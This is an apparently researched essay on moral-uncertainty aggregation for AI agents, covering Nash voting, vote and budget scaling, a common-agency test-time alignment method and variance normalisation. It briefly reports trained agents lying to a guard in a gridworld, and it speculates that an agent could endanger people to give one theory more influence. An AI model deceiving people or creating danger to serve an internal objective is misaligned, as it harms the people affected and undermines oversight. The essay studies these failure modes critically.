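Suppose an agent has only one decision to make and there are two theories, each with a budget of 1 under the absolute-value cost. Theory 1 has a credence $c$ above 0.5 and puts its whole budget on its favourite action, A. Weighted by credence, this vote puts A ahead of every other action by $c$.

Theory 2 would like some other action, B, to win. It can vote for B, against A, or both, but each unit it spends narrows the gap between them by the same amount, $1-c$. Its whole budget therefore leaves A ahead by at least

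$$c-(1-c)=2c-1>0$$

and A wins whatever theory 2 does. No equilibrium can have a different outcome, because theory 1 could always change its votes and get A.

This argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the theories' values, so the stakes make no difference. In the classic trolley problem, an agent with a credence of 0.49 in utilitarianism would not save ten people, or even a million. Ecoffet and Lehman's trained agents behaved as the argument predicts. For every number of people on the track, they followed whichever theory had the higher credence.

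A compromise option also cannot win under Nash voting. In the double trolley problem, the agents either pushed the large man or did nothing, depending on which theory had the higher credence. They never chose the compromise of switching the trolley onto the two people, apart from what Ecoffet and Lehman call minor artifacts.

Random dictator has the same two faults, but it gives the theory with less credence a chance to decide. In the example where two theories value three actions at 0, 99, 100 and 100, 99, 0, random dictator gives a theory with a credence of 0.49 an expected value of 49, while Nash voting gives it 0. In a single decision, equal budgets leave nearly half the credence without influence, even though they seem to follow Proportional Say faithfully.

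### My favourite theory

Nash voting here reduces to a rule philosophers call "My Favourite Theory", which tells an agent to follow the theory in which it has the most credence. The name, which Gustafsson traces to Ted Lockhart, was meant to be disparaging. In *In defence of my favourite theory*, Gustafsson and Torpman (2014) argue that the rule makes an agent's choices consistent over time without comparing value between theories. They also argue that its main rivals either need a non-arbitrary way to make such comparisons or are open to moral versions of a money pump, a series of choices that each look acceptable but together leave the agent worse off.

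That defence does not apply to Nash voting in general. When one budget has to cover several decisions, control can pass from one theory to the other within an episode, and the agent then loses the consistency that comes from always obeying the same theory.

The two rules also give different results when several theories agree. In the earlier example, a person has 10% credence in egoism and 9% in each of ten versions of utilitarianism. My Favourite Theory picks egoism. Under Nash voting, if the ten versions favour the same action, each can spend its budget on that action, and their combined weight of 0.9 exceeds egoism's 0.1.

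### Two trolleys on one budget

A theory that faces only one decision gains nothing by saving votes. To see what happens when saving votes can help, Ecoffet and Lehman put two classic trolley problems into one episode. The budgets did not refill between the two problems, and the number of people on the track in the second was unknown until it began.

Utilitarianism now has to decide how many votes to save for the second problem. If $X$ people are on the first track, failing to switch loses it $X-1$. The number on the second track averages 5.5, so the expected loss there is 4.5. Utilitarianism should therefore save most of its votes when two people are on the first track and spend them when there are ten. The trained agents were somewhat sensitive to the stakes in the first problem, though the decision boundary was ragged. In the second problem, the theories have no later decision to save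 for, so they vote as in a single decision, with whatever votes remain.

The economist Alessandra Casella has studied the same idea for committees. *Storable votes* (Casella, 2005) proposed letting members of a committee that meets regularly save a vote for a later meeting, so that they can use more votes where they care more. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested the version closest to Nash voting in the laboratory. In that version, each member starts with a fixed budget of votes for a series of yes-or-no decisions. *Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2005) explains that a minority that would lose every ordinary vote can win occasionally by concentrating its votes on the issues it considers most important.

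The same thing happens between theories. To be certain of winning all of $n$ decisions, a theory must be able to outvote its rival's entire budget $n$ times, because the rival might be saving everything for any one of them. With credence $c$, this requires

$$c>n(1-c)\quad\text{or}\quad c>\frac{n}{n+1}$$

The credence a theory needs for total control rises from one half for a single decision to two thirds for two decisions and about 0.91 for ten, so longer episodes better protect theories with low credence.

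They also make the game harder to solve. Suppose two theories have credences of 0.6 and 0.4 and face two equally important decisions. If the larger theory puts 0.3 on each, the smaller one can win a decision by putting all 0.4 on it. If that choice were predictable, the larger theory could win both. Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game, after a story about two commanders who divide their soldiers among several battlefields. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) applies it to a committee in which a fixed majority and a fixed minority disagree about everything. Each member has as many votes as there are issues, the issues matter equally, and all votes are cast at once. The minority has to concentrate its votes and be unpredictable about where.

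In the laboratory, players in the minority understood this immediately. Their exact choices differed from the equilibrium, but they won about as often as the theory predicts. Minorities half the size of the majority won 25% of issues, and those two thirds the size won 33%. These minorities correspond to credences of 0.33 and 0.40, so their influence was fairly close to proportional. With a separate budget for each issue, they would have won nothing. The figures are only a rough guide to what two neural networks would do over a sequence of decisions, because the experiment had several people on each side and presented all the issues at once.

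Casella and her co-authors note that the guessing game arises when voters know which issues matter most to the other side. In Ecoffet and Lehman's experiment, both networks know this because they see the number of people on the track. The deontology network can predict when the utilitarian network is likely to use many votes, and can save its own for the other problem. If equilibrium requires unpredictable voting, plotting the mean votes hides the strategy and could make the boundary look ragged. Ecoffet and Lehman attribute the raggedness to unstable training, which is compatible with this explanation.

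The same agent, with the same credences and the same people on the track, can also decide differently depending on whether another trolley problem follows before the budget refills. This is a practical difficulty because, while a gridworld episode has an obvious end, someone would have to choose one for a household robot, and that choice would affect which theory wins.

### Hiding the opponent

Ecoffet and Lehman suspected that Nash voting fails to compromise partly because each theory's network has too much information about its opponent and can counter it perfectly. To test this, they trained agents on the double trolley problem with a third set of values, an "altered deontology" that scores pushing the large man at −1 and switching at −4, which they do not present as a serious moral view. During training, each network played utilitarianism, deontology or altered deontology at random, and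 had information about its own role but not its opponent's. When they tested utilitarianism against ordinary deontology, the agent occasionally chose the compromise of switching.

This is weaker support than it looks. In a single decision, a theory with more than half the credence can beat every possible vote by putting its whole budget on its favourite, so keeping the opponent's identity secret should change nothing. The compromises must come from something this argument leaves out. One possibility is that an episode in the gridworld takes several moves that share one budget, so even the larger theory has to guess which moves its opponent will spend votes on. Another is that the networks had not settled, as this was one of the unstable experiments.

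### Three theories can agree on a second choice

All of these experiments had two theories, and the lack of compromise depends on that. The following example does not come from Ecoffet and Lehman. It has three theories, none with more than half the credence, and four actions:

| | Credence | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 0.40 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Theory 2 | 0.35 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
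| Theory 3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

Suppose theories 2 and 3 put their whole budgets on D and theory 1 puts its whole budget on A. D wins by 0.60 to 0.40, even though no theory ranks it first.

No theory can do better by changing only its own votes. Theory 1 is already using all its weight, and moving votes from supporting A to opposing D leaves the gap between them at 0.20. Theory 2 would prefer B, but its weight of 0.35 is too small to lift B above A, which has 0.40. If theory 2 stopped supporting D, A would win and theory 2 would get 0 instead of 90. Theory 3 is in the same position with even less weight. The votes are therefore in equilibrium, even though the absolute-value cost is the same one that rules out compromise between two theories.

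My Favourite Theory would choose A here. Nash voting might too, because there is a second equilibrium in which every theory votes for its own favourite and A wins with 0.40. Theories 2 and 3 would both be better off if they both switched their votes to D, but if only one switched, D would still have fewer votes than A. Which equilibrium a set of networks would find is an open question, and it might depend on something as arbitrary as their starting weights.

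### Why a quadratic cost unsettles the vote

With the quadratic cost, Ecoffet and Lehman's agents sometimes chose the compromise in the double trolley problem when the two credences were nearly equal. Ecoffet and Lehman concluded that this was probably an accident of training rather than a real improvement, because training was very unstable and, in the guard problem, the same cost led agents to lie to the guard and then not push.

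A calculation that is not in their paper suggests a more specific cause. Take one decision with $k$ actions, and give each of two theories a budget of 1, so that the squares of its votes add up to 1. To protect its favourite against every other action at once, the larger theory does best to vote $\sqrt{(k-1)/k}$ for it and $-1/\sqrt{k(k-1)}$ on each of the rest. This gives the favourite a lead of $\sqrt{k/(k-1)}$ over each of them, before weighting. But the smaller theory needs only one action to get past the favourite. It can vote $1/\sqrt2$ for that action and $-1/\sqrt2$ against the favourite, which closes a gap of $\sqrt2$. The larger theory can force its favourite through only if $c\sqrt{k/(k-1)}>(1-c)\sqrt2$, or

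$$c>\frac{\sqrt2}{\sqrt2+\sqrt{k/(k-1)}}$$

For two actions this is 0.5, the same as with the absolute-value cost. It is 0.536 for three actions and 0.55 for four, and it approaches 0.586 as the number of actions grows.

When the credence in utilitarianism is between one half and the threshold, the votes can cycle, with each theory changing its votes in response to the other's. One example is the double trolley problem with more than two people on the main track, when the credences are 0.52 in utilitarianism and 0.48 in deontology and the theories vote directly on the three outcomes.

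- Utilitarianism votes for pushing and against doing nothing. Pushing now leads doing nothing by 0.735, and deontology can close only 0.679. But pushing leads switching by just 0.368, so deontology votes for switching, and the compromise wins.
- Utilitarianism moves its opposing votes from doing nothing to switching. Pushing wins again.
- Doing nothing is now undefended against. Deontology votes for it and it wins.
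- Utilitarianism moves its opposing votes back to where they began, pushing wins, and deontology returns to supporting the compromise.

Splitting its opposing votes evenly does not help utilitarianism either, because pushing then leads each alternative by 0.637, and deontology can close that gap. In this range of credences, no pair of fixed votes is an equilibrium, so any equilibrium must involve randomized votes. A network with its randomness switched off will show one arbitrary point in the cycle, which is sometimes the compromise.

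The cycle requires the smaller theory to have at least two outcomes that it prefers to the larger theory's favourite. In the classic problem it has only one, and Ecoffet and Lehman got identical results from both cost functions there, with one trolley or two. They also got identical results in the doomsday problem, where neither theory favours the third outcome. So the calculation fits the cases where the quadratic cost made a difference. But it simplifies the real agents, which vote on four moves at each of several steps, and nobody has tested whether the compromises fall inside the predicted band.

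### When there is no stable answer

Even under the absolute-value cost, training was stable only in the single-decision trolley problems, where the theory with the larger budget has a vote that beats any opposing vote. Training was unstable when one budget covered two trolleys and when the opponent was hidden. Nash voting was "completely unstable" in a supplementary experiment with two double trolley problems in a row, and Ecoffet and Lehman were unsure whether a stable equilibrium exists there. The agent's moral behaviour could therefore depend on when training stopped.

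Ecoffet and Lehman speculate, without proof, that Nash voting satisfies IIA but not Pareto. They suspect it violates Pareto because Nash equilibria can be bad for every player, and that it satisfies IIA because it handled added options better than variance voting in their experiments.

The conjecture does not hold for two theories and a single decision under the absolute-value cost, because the rule then always follows the more credible theory and so satisfies both conditions. Arrow's theorem allows this because a rule that always follows one theory is a dictatorship.

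The Pareto half of the conjecture is easy to confirm with three theories. We can add an action E to the earlier table that every theory ranks last. If all three put their whole budgets on E, it wins, and no theory can prevent this alone. Theory 1 could move its 0.40 to another action, but E would still win with 0.60. The outcome is absurd, but it is an equilibrium. Networks that start out voting at random are unlikely to reach it, because voting for its worst option never helps a theory.

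The part about IIA is harder to assess because, by the same reasoning, any action can win in some equilibrium when no theory has half the credence. Nash voting doesn't specify which equilibrium to select, so whether an added option changes the agent's choice depends on the one reached in training.

Ecoffet and Lehman also worry that a theory might steer the agent into situations where a great deal is at stake for its rivals, so that they use up their votes and it can control what follows. They did not investigate this, but it is plausible because every vote a theory casts is deducted from its budget, even if the vote turns out to be unnecessary. If deontology could bring about an early emergency in which ten lives depend on the agent, utilitarianism would have to use many votes in case deontology opposed the rescue. Deontology could then cast no votes and keep its full budget for the rest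 of the episode. The agent would have put people in danger to give one moral theory more influence over later decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest borrowing methods that encourage cooperation between separately trained agents, but whether those methods would work here is unknown.

### Objectives that pay a language model

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, also let objectives compete for influence over one agent. Their method steers an already trained language model towards several goals at once, such as being helpful and being harmless. It uses the economic theory of common agency, in which several parties, called principals, each offer payments to influence the same agent. They claim that their method has a unique equilibrium, which Nash voting lacks.

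A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each candidate token, objective $j$ has a reward $q^j$, and the user gives the objective a weight $w^j$. The objective then offers an incentive $y^j$ of between zero and $w^jq^j$. If $Y$ is the sum of the offers, the model changes its original probabilities $\pi_0$ to

$$\pi^*(Y)\;\propto\;\pi_0\,e^{Y/\tau}$$

where a larger $\tau$ keeps it closer to its original behaviour. An objective gains when the model favours tokens it values but loses whatever it pays, so it would like the other objectives to do the paying.

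The important difference from Nash voting is that the model responds smoothly, so a slightly larger offer makes a token slightly more likely. In Nash voting, a tiny change in the vote totals can flip the action, and this sudden jump makes the theories keep changing their votes in response to one another. Chen and colleagues argue that there can be only one equilibrium policy, because the equilibrium is the maximum of a function with a single peak.

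The proof may be wrong. It identifies the equilibrium with the maximum of the weighted rewards minus a penalty for departing from $\pi_0$, but another theorem in the same paper uses a penalty $J$ times as large, where $J$ is the number of objectives. With two or more objectives, the maxima generally differ, so the two descriptions cannot both be right.

The guarantees for the algorithm are also limited. Chen and colleagues prove that if it converges, no small change to the result offers a first-order improvement, but they do not prove that it converges. Another theorem, on robustness to noisy rewards, requires a very large $\tau$. With their 50 candidate tokens and two objectives, $\tau$ would have to be nearly two million times a bound on how far the objectives' offers fall short of their maximum, whereas the experiments used $\tau = 0.1$.

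On 1,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the method more than doubled the best competitor's score on a standard measure of the range and quality of trade-offs, from 114 to 261. In a test with three objectives, the gain was small, from 7.17 to 7.26.

A designer could try smoothing Nash voting in the same way, by making actions with higher vote totals more likely instead of always taking the one with the most votes. That might stabilize training, but every action would keep some probability, so over a long enough series of decisions the agent would again press the doomsday button.

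The common-agency game doesn't solve the problem of missing units either. An objective can offer at most its weight times its reward, so multiplying its reward by ten lets it offer ten times as much. Chen and colleagues' method therefore suits rewards that already share a scale. In Nash voting, a theory gains no votes by multiplying all its values by ten. The common-agency game also has no budget to carry from one token to the next.

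## Vote scaling and budget scaling: how credence enters the count

Nash voting gives every theory the same budget and uses credence to determine how much each vote counts. This is vote scaling, in which a theory's credence is its share of an imagined electorate whose members all have the same budget. Budget scaling, which seems just as natural, counts all votes equally and gives a theory with twice the credence twice the budget. Each theory is then a single voter, and its credence is its share of the total budget. Ecoffet and Lehman treat both methods as readings of Proportional Say and adopt vote scaling.

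Under the absolute-value cost used in the paper's main experiments, scaling a theory's votes by its credence is equivalent to scaling its budget. A theory with a credence of 0.4 can either cast 1 vote that counts for 0.4 or cast 0.4 of a vote that counts in full, and the effect is the same however it spreads its votes over actions and steps. The two methods differ when the cost is not proportional to the votes, as with the quadratic cost.

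### Splitting a theory in two

Ecoffet and Lehman show the difference between vote scaling and budget scaling with the classic trolley problem. An agent with a credence of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism faces a single decision, and votes have a quadratic cost. For simplicity, the theories can vote only in favour of actions, so each spends its whole budget on its favourite.

Under budget scaling, deontology has a budget of 0.4, which gives it √0.4, or about 0.63, votes for doing nothing. Utilitarianism's budget of 0.6 gives it about 0.77 votes for switching, and switching wins with 55% of the vote. Then the designer learns of a subtle distinction between two forms of deontology and gives each a credence of 0.2. Both still favour doing nothing, and each has √0.2, or about 0.45, votes. Together they have about 0.89 votes, so doing nothing wins with 54%.

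| | Budget scaling: nothing | Budget scaling: switch | Vote scaling: nothing | Vote scaling: switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deontology at 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Two deontologies at 0.2 each | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The problem is that, under a quadratic cost, a voter's first votes use the least budget per vote, and a second copy of a theory starts again from its own first vote.

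The same calculation works for any cost of the form $|v|^p$. Under budget scaling, a theory with credence $C$ can cast $C^{1/p}$ votes for its favourite. If it splits into $m$ equal copies, together they cast

$$m\left(\frac{C}{m}\right)^{1/p}=m^{\,1-1/p}\;C^{1/p}$$

so splitting multiplies the total by $m^{1-1/p}$. Under vote scaling, each copy casts 1 vote with a weight of $C/m$, and the total is $C$ whatever $m$ is. When $p=1$, the factor is 1 and budget scaling is safe too. When $p=2$, it is $\sqrt m$, so four copies have twice the votes of the original. As $p$ grows, the factor approaches $m$, and the rule comes close to giving every theory one vote regardless of its credence.

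Under the quadratic cost, a split theory beats a single rival if its total credence times the number of copies exceeds the rival's credence. Two copies of deontology were enough, because 2 × 0.4 exceeds 0.6. Even a view with a credence of 0.01 could beat a rival with 0.99 if it were split into a hundred versions. Ecoffet and Lehman consider this a serious risk because most ethical theories have countless variants, and an edge case may reveal that what seemed to be one theory is actually two. They therefore use only vote scaling.

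When a theory is split into copies, vote scaling ensures that they can cast the same combined votes as the original, but not that they will coordinate. Suppose, in an example that is not from the paper, that a theory with a credence of 0.6 values action A at 100, D at 90 and B at 0, while a rival with 0.4 favours B. The undivided theory can always get A. If it is split into two copies at 0.3 and both put their whole budgets on D, D beats B by 0.6 to 0.4. Neither copy can then get A by changing only its own votes, because if one moved its votes to A, A and D would each have 0.3 and B would win. The copies can therefore get stuck on their second choice. A designer could prevent this by training identical theories as one network, but would first have to notice that they are identical.

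### What vote scaling gives up

Vote scaling has its own disadvantage for theories with low credence. Their best tactic over a long episode is to concentrate their votes on the few decisions that matter most to them. Under a quadratic cost, concentrating votes uses up more of the budget than spreading them out, and vote scaling does not compensate for this.

Take $n$ decisions with two options each, and let the larger of two theories have credence $c$. Under budget scaling, it can be certain of winning every decision only if $c$ is above $n/(n+1)$, and this threshold is the same for every $p$. Under vote scaling with a quadratic cost, the larger theory can spend $1/n$ of its budget on each decision, which gives it a weighted vote of $c/\sqrt n$ every time. That beats anything the smaller theory can do if

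$$c>\frac{\sqrt n}{1+\sqrt n}$$

With a quadratic cost and ten decisions, the threshold is about 0.76 under vote scaling and 0.91 under budget scaling. A theory with a credence of 0.2 could lose all ten decisions under vote scaling, while budget scaling would leave it some chance of winning one. With an absolute-value cost, both thresholds are 0.91. A designer who wants a quadratic cost therefore has to choose between protecting theories with low credence and making the result independent of how theories are divided.

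The case for a quadratic cost is weaker here than in an election. Ecoffet and Lehman cite work by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl on quadratic voting, where the standard argument assumes that people buy votes with money. Suppose each extra vote has the same small chance $q$ of changing the result, and a voter would gain $u$ dollars from the change. Since $v$ votes cost $v^2$ dollars, one more costs about $2v$ dollars, and the voter stops buying at $v=qu/2$. Each person's votes are then proportional to what they stand to gain, so the option with the larger total gain wins.

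When a theory votes, it gives up the chance to use those votes later, rather than money, and it measures that loss in its own units. If all its values were ten times as large, the gains from voting now and later would both be ten times as large, so its votes would stay the same, as Proportional Say requires. But this also means that the votes do not indicate which theory has more to gain, and without a common unit there is no total gain to maximise. The efficiency argument therefore does not apply under either kind of scaling.

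A quadratic cost does at least encourage a theory to vote in proportion to its stakes across its own decisions. For utilitarianism, failing to switch the trolley means a net loss of nine lives when ten people are on the track and one life when there are two. If every vote had the same chance of affecting the outcome, utilitarianism would vote nine times as strongly in the first case, whereas with an absolute-value cost it would spend its whole budget on the ten-person case. But when two theories can anticipate each other, votes differ in their chance of affecting the outcome, since any vote beyond what is needed to win is wasted.

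### Which other rules survive splitting

Random dictator passes the same test, because the chances of drawing the copies add up to the chance of drawing the original. Variance voting also passes. It multiplies each theory's rescaled values by its credence and adds the results. Identical copies have identical rescaled values, so two copies with credence 0.2 each contribute the same total as one theory with credence 0.4.

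*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) shows that a bargaining rule can pass too. Its version of the Nash bargaining solution raises each theory's gain over the disagreement point to the power of the theory's credence, then multiplies the results. If a theory with gain $x$ splits into copies with credences $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the product is unchanged because $x^{\alpha}x^{\beta}=x^{\alpha+\beta}$. The usual form of the solution has no exponents and would fail, because each extra copy would multiply the product by the same gain again.

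My Favourite Theory fails because it follows egoism at 10% credence over ten versions of utilitarianism at 9% each. Gustafsson and Torpman answer that two theories are versions of the same one only if the agent is certain she will never face a situation where they prescribe different things. MacAskill and colleagues reply that real people would then have tiny credences in every theory. In their example, Tracy is almost certain of prioritarianism (which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off) but unsure how much extra weight to give. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions and 2% in utilitarianism. Even when all 98 versions agree on a choice, she would have to follow utilitarianism.

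Gustafsson later suggested grouping theories that are comparable with one another and following the group with the most credence. MacAskill and colleagues point out that this does not help Tracy if the 98 versions are not comparable. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson has since raised a separate objection, that over a sequence of decisions the rule can prescribe choices with a lower expected value than the opposite choices according to every theory the agent believes in. He argues that variance normalisation has the same problem.

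### Merging comparable theories first

Real versions of a theory are harder to handle than identical copies because they differ in some way, and a designer has to decide whether they should vote separately. Merging comparable theories with MEC before the vote, as Ecoffet and Lehman do, brings back a counting problem, even with vote scaling.

This example is not from the paper. Option A does 1 unit more good for people than option B but causes 1.9 units more suffering to animals. One form of utilitarianism counts only people, so it favours A by 1, while another also counts animals, so it favours B by 0.9. The agent has a credence of 0.3 in each form of utilitarianism and 0.4 in a deontology that favours B.

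With only two options, per-decision normalisation makes the gap between them the same size for every theory, so each theory's vote depends only on its credence. If all three theories vote separately, B wins by 0.7 to 0.3. If the two forms of utilitarianism merge first, their average favours A by 0.05. Normalisation then enlarges this gap to the same size as the remaining theory's, and the merged theory votes with the combined credence of 0.6, so A wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If the second form had favoured B by 1.1 instead of 0.9, the merged theory would also have favoured B, and B would have won unanimously.

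Nash voting gives the same two results in a single decision. Under random dictator, merging raises the chance of A from 30% to 60%. The outcome depends on which theories the designer considers comparable, and it is often unclear which theories are. MacAskill and colleagues think it is obvious how to compare two forms of utilitarianism that agree about humans and disagree about animals, but they see no principled way to compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism.

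They do not discuss this example, but a related one leads them to reject merging first, a procedure one of them had previously defended. Suppose an agent has a credence of 4/9 in a theory that only ranks the options, with A first, then B, then C. It also has credence in two comparable theories, 2/9 in one that values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one that values them at 0, 10 and 20. The comparable theories merge into one that ranks C first, with a credence of 5/9, and C wins. If the agent stops believing in the theory that values A at 20, its credences become 4/7 in the theory that only ranks the options and 3/7 in the theory that values C at 20. A then wins, so the agent has switched to A because it lost confidence in a theory that ranked A first.

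MacAskill and colleagues therefore tentatively prefer to normalise comparable theories together in a single step. The theories stay separate but share a scale, and the designer divides all their values by one spread calculated for the whole group. In the example with animals, this gives about 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B, close to the result of voting separately. Like merging, it also reflects differences in strength between the theories. If the second utilitarianism favoured B by only 0.1, its vote would shrink accordingly, while separate normalisation would still treat the two forms as equally strong.

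In *Vive la Différence?*, Tarsney tentatively defends aggregation in several stages as the least bad option. He considers a wider range of theories than Ecoffet and Lehman do. Some assign numbers to options, some only rank them, and some only permit or forbid them, so no single rule suits them all. In Ecoffet and Lehman's framework every theory assigns numbers, so this reason for working in stages does not apply.

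Tarsney also pointed out to MacAskill and colleagues that uncertainty about facts can cause the same trouble within a single theory. Suppose a theory values A at 20 and C at 0 in one state of the world and the reverse in another, and the agent gives the two states probabilities of 2/5 and 3/5. The expected values are 8 and 12, and normalising them makes this gap of 4 count as much as a gap of 20 would. MacAskill and colleagues respond by taking the expectation over facts and theories together, which overrides any moral theory that rejects expected value. A reinforcement-learning agent can face this problem because a Q-value is already an average over possible outcomes.

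How much either problem matters depends on which decisions are used to calculate the spread. Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting normalises across states, so a near-tie in one state can remain a near-tie. If the merged utilitarianism typically has a gap of 1 between two options, its lead of 0.05 for A counts for only 0.03. If deontology's gap in this decision is typical for it, its preference for B counts for 0.4, and B wins.

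## Variance normalisation for a single choice

Dividing each theory's values by their spread began as a proposal in moral philosophy, for a person with one decision to make and several theories that share no unit. The person rescales the theories until their values are equally spread out, then applies MEC. With $n$ options, and $W_i(a)$ for the value of option $a$ under theory $i$, the theory's mean and standard deviation are

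$$\mu_i=\frac1n\sum_a W_i(a),\qquad \sigma_i=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_a\bigl(W_i(a)-\mu_i\bigr)^2}$$

and the person chooses the option with the highest

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{W_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Statisticians call the fraction a z-score. Subtracting the mean shifts every option's value by the same amount, so only the division can affect the choice. If a theory values every option equally, its standard deviation is zero and the rule leaves its values unchanged, since they can't affect the choice.

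Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so equalising one across theories also equalises the other. But the method must divide each theory's values by their standard deviation. The forum post *Comparing Utilities* describes it as dividing by the variance, which would not work. If all of a theory's values were ten times as large, its variance would be a hundred times as large, so dividing by the variance would leave the theory with a tenth of its former influence.

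### A worked example

MacAskill and colleagues give a case with three options and two theories that each have a credence of one half. The last three columns show the rule applied to this case.

| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 1, z-score | Theory 2, z-score | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.30 |
| B | 9 | 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| C | 0 | 100 | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.30 |

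Theory 1 has a mean of 6.33 and a standard deviation of 4.50. Theory 2 has a mean of 63.3 and a standard deviation of 45.0. Under theory 1, option B is 2.67 above the mean, which is 2.67 / 4.50 = 0.59 standard deviations.

B wins easily, as one would hope for an option that is nearly the best under both theories. Adding the raw values would have picked C, by 50 to 49.5, only because theory 2's values are on a larger scale. Multiplying theory 2's values by a thousand would not change the last three columns.

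### Theories without an exchange rate

MacAskill and colleagues show how an apparent common unit between two theories can fail. Suppose a drug would give Annie and Betty nine more years of life each. Under both utilitarianism and prioritarianism, saving both women is twice as good as saving one, so one might try to equate the value of saving one life across the theories. Let the prioritarian value of a life be the square root of its length. If each woman has lived 16 years, saving one is worth 9 under utilitarianism and √25 − √16 = 1 under prioritarianism. If each has lived 64 years, the values are 9 and about 0.54. One prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units in the first case and about 16.5 in the second, so the shared ratio doesn't give a stable exchange rate.

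Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the mathematics of the variance rule in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), a note that grew out of conversations with MacAskill about moral uncertainty. MacAskill defended the rule under the name "variance voting" in his doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014). Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord gave full proofs and compared the rule with more alternatives in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020). Chapter 4 of *Moral Uncertainty* draws heavily on that article. All these texts favour variance, but they differ on how strong the arguments are and on which options should count towards the spread.

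### Other ways to equalise theories

The philosopher Ted Lockhart had proposed a simpler rule in 2000, the principle of equity among moral theories. It rescales the theories so that their best options are equal in value, and so are their worst. In the worked example, this turns theory 2's values into 0, 9 and 10, and B wins again.

Equal ranges can still give one theory far too much influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues imagine Sophie, who has a credence of 0.01 in an absolute ban on lying and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism bounded above at ten billion happy lives and below at ten billion lives of agony. A murderer is at the door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges over all possible options, lying is as bad under the ban as the whole difference between utilitarianism's best and worst worlds. Suppose the family has four members and each life saved is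 one of the 20 billion steps between those extremes. Sophie should then tell the murderer the truth unless her credence in the ban is below about one in five billion.

The ban has this much influence because it puts every option at either the top or the bottom of its range, while utilitarianism puts most options near the middle. With ten options and a range of 10, a theory that puts five options at each end has a standard deviation of 5. A theory with one option at each end and eight in the middle has a standard deviation of about 2.2. Equalising the standard deviations therefore cuts the first theory's relative influence by more than half.

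Whether that is enough to help Sophie depends on numbers the article does not supply. If half of all options involve a lie, the gap between lying and not lying is two standard deviations under the ban. At her credences, she should then lie only if utilitarianism's standard deviation is below about 200 lives. Variance improves on range here, but it can still give the answer that made range look absurd.

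Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objected that Lockhart's choice was arbitrary, since one could instead equalise the distance from the mean to the maximum. He meant this as a challenge, but the idea has some merit. The forum post *Best utility normalisation method to date?* treats the mean as the result of acting at random, so that equalising this distance gives every theory an equal chance to pull the outcome from random towards its own optimum. The post also acknowledges that "acting at random" is not well defined. The economist Amartya Sen had earlier suggested giving the worst option 0 and making all the values sum to 1, which, for a fixed number of options, equalises the distance from the mean to the minimum.

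Both rules treat mirror-image theories unequally, an objection that Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make with diagrams. As a numerical example, suppose there are ten options, one of which is a gamble. Theory 1 values the gamble at 0 and every other option at 10, while Theory 2 values the gamble at 10 and every other option at 0.

| Quantity made equal | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Credence in theory 2 needed to gamble |
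|---|---|---|---|
| Mean to maximum | 1 | 9 | above 0.9 |
| Mean to minimum | 9 | 1 | above 0.1 |
| Range | 10 | 10 | above 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 3 | 3 | above 0.5 |

Each theory is the other with good and bad reversed, so it is hard to see why one should count nine times as much as the other. But this objection assumes that rare, extremely good options deserve the same treatment as rare, extremely bad ones. Someone who thinks avoiding disasters has priority might welcome the result in the first row.

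The Borda count uses only rankings. In the worked example it produces a three-way tie, and if the credence in theory 1 rises to 0.51, it picks A. It then ranks A above B even though theory 1's preference for A over B covers only a tenth of that theory's range and theory 2's preference for B over A covers nine tenths of its own. When the sizes of the gaps are known, the Borda count ignores information that matters.

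### Distance from indifference

These cases count against the older rules, but they don't show that variance is the right quantity to normalise. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore offer two definitions of a theory's influence to try to make precise the idea of "equal say", their counterpart of Proportional Say.

The first definition starts from a theory under which all options are equally good. Such a theory has no influence on any decision, so one can measure another theory's influence by how far its values are from indifference. With two options, each theory is a point on a graph, with the value of A on one axis and the value of B on the other. The indifferent theories form the diagonal. For a theory at (−4, 1), the nearest point on the diagonal is (−1.5, −1.5), about 3.54 away. A theory at (3, 4) is about 0.71 from the diagonal. To give the two theories equal influence, one scales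 the first theory's values down or the second's up until the distances match.

With $n$ options the geometry is the same in $n$ dimensions. The nearest indifferent theory gives every option the mean value, and the distance to it is

$$\sqrt{\sum_a\bigl(W_i(a)-\mu_i\bigr)^2}=\sqrt n\;\sigma_i$$

Equal distances therefore mean equal standard deviations. (The article's appendix leaves out the $\sqrt n$, which makes no difference within one decision because every theory faces the same number of options.)

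This argument assumes that distance is straight-line (Euclidean) distance. If distance is instead the sum of the differences along each axis (taxicab distance), equal say means an equal average distance from the median option. If it is only the largest difference on any axis, equal say means equal ranges, which is Lockhart's rule. MacAskill had already acknowledged in his thesis that taxicab distance was about as intuitive as Euclidean distance. The article gives all three results and says that Euclidean distance is "not obviously correct". *Moral Uncertainty* omits this caveat and overclaims by presenting variance as the only method that passes.

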